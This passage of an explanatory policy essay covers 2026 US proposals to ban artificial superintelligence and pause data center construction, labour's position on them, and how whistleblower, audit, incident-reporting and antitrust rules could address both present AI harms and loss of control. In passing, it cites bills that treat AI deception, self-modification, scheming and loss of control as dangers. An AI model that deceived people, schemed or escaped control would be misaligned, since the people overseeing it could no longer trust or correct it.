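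*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more loosely than usual. The definition covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. As of late 2026, AI models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a strict official might apply the permanent ban to products that millions of people use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, but the definition needs to be narrower if that is the intention.

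The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

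Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

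Planners would disagree with one another about the bill. It fits Scher and colleagues' proposal fairly well, because both aim to stop development worldwide, but it would outlaw the superintelligence that Plan A ends with. The Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the declaration in March, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Planners can more easily support a ban that scientists and the public can lift than a permanent one.

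Critics from AI ethics and labor might also want changes. Sanders and Casar's summary describes an advisory board of AI experts, with no seats reserved for workers or civil rights groups. The summary has nothing on wages, discrimination or data work, though Sanders has addressed some of these subjects in other bills.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders was still urging the Senate in early December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

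### Why the AFL-CIO won't back a data center moratorium

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Their proposal combines the two camps' arguments more closely than the ban does. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. Ocasio-Cortez talks about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills in the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

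*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out what the later laws would have to guarantee. Local people could approve or reject a data center, taxpayers would not subsidise it, and it could not raise anyone's electric bill. Builders would have to use union labor and pay prevailing wages.

Even so, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler indicated to Mueller, a reporter for Semafor, that she would not support a moratorium. Members had debated data centers at the federation's convention and agreed to accept those that have the community's support, pay their fair share, use water and power carefully, and provide good union jobs. The bill sets nearly the same conditions, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction until Congress had guaranteed them, whereas the AFL-CIO wants to win them while its members keep working.

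Construction workers have a stake in this. The president of the electrical workers' union wrote in 2025 that AI and clean energy had created a "historic opportunity" for the union to grow, according to Mills Rodrigo. But the federation's position may be hard to hold where people don't want data centers at all. Giella reports that 70 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed building them nearby, and that voters in the November midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them.

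A moratorium on new data centers would be a fairly crude way to delay superintelligence. Companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have and build new ones abroad. The proposal would help by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, but it would still block a hospital's new data center because of what an AI company might do with a different one.

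A union can consistently oppose both superintelligence and a moratorium on data center construction, because an electrician earns the same whatever the chips are used for. Holding both positions would be harder if Sanders and Casar's pause took effect. AI companies that couldn't train larger models would probably cancel some data centers, and the AFL-CIO would then have to decide how much construction work it would give up.

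### Who stayed away?

Three of the best-known institutes that study present harms, AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society, are not among the organisations that endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, but that doesn't prove they refused. Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, signed as an individual, and Data & Society joined the Future of Life Institute on the workers' letter.

DAIR's absence is the least surprising, given its reply to the 2023 pause letter. For Bender and Hanna, signing a call to ban superintelligence would mean treating it as a real prospect. The ban might also use up political effort that could have gone into a law on hiring software, though someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still sign, believing a ban would do no harm.

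Other critics might object to joining a coalition that includes Bannon. A scholar who studies how governments use AI against immigrants, for example, has good reason not to share a platform with him, even if the two agree about OpenAI. Phillips defends the warnings of danger from a left-wing position, which shows that socialists can take superintelligence seriously without joining such a coalition.

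### The same law for two purposes

Both camps support whistleblower protection, audits, incident reporting and limits on company power. They would want different versions of each.

| Measure | To reduce present harms | To prevent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Covers contractors and data workers, including those abroad | Covers researchers at AI companies and gives them a secure way to report dangerous tests |
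| Audits | Check many ordinary systems in use and publish the results | Check a few very large models before and during training, and keep some results secret |
| Incident reports | Come from anyone affected, about any system that makes decisions about people | Come from developers within hours, about the most capable systems |
| Limits on company power | Break up dominant companies | Keep large projects few enough to inspect |

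Coxon's resignation shows why planners want whistleblower protection. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Coxon describes executives and senior researchers who moderate their public statements but express fear in private. If employees could report such fears to a regulator without losing their careers, they might not have to resign first. But the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 mainly protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They would not help a labeler in Nairobi who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a contractor. Lawmakers could cover both kinds of worker by protecting anyone who works on an AI system, whoever pays them.

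Audits raise a similar problem of scope. A discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan would set up licensed organisations to verify AI companies' safety work. Its transparency duties apply to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the firm behind the Latin American child-welfare model would almost certainly be too small. An auditor who finds that a model can help someone make a virus should tell the government and not the public, but secrecy can also hide problems, as the unpublished audit of the child-welfare model shows.

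One Senate bill, S. 2938, almost satisfies both camps on incident reporting. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, scheming by an AI system, and significant erosion of civil liberties. But the bill covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so like the plans' compute limits, it would miss most of the software that has caused people to lose their benefits or their freedom. A lawmaker could keep that threshold for loss of control and drop it for civil liberties, since a wrongful arrest does the same damage however much compute the software used.

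Limits on company power are the hardest point for planners and critics to reconcile. Coxon thinks incidents like the Hugging Face break-in have made it more viable for American AI companies to agree to slow down. An antitrust lawyer could see such an agreement as competitors conspiring to hold back a product. Critics of big technology companies would worry that the companies could use the talks to fix prices or keep out rivals. Planners and critics could both accept a pace set by law, which would bind every company without requiring a deal between them.
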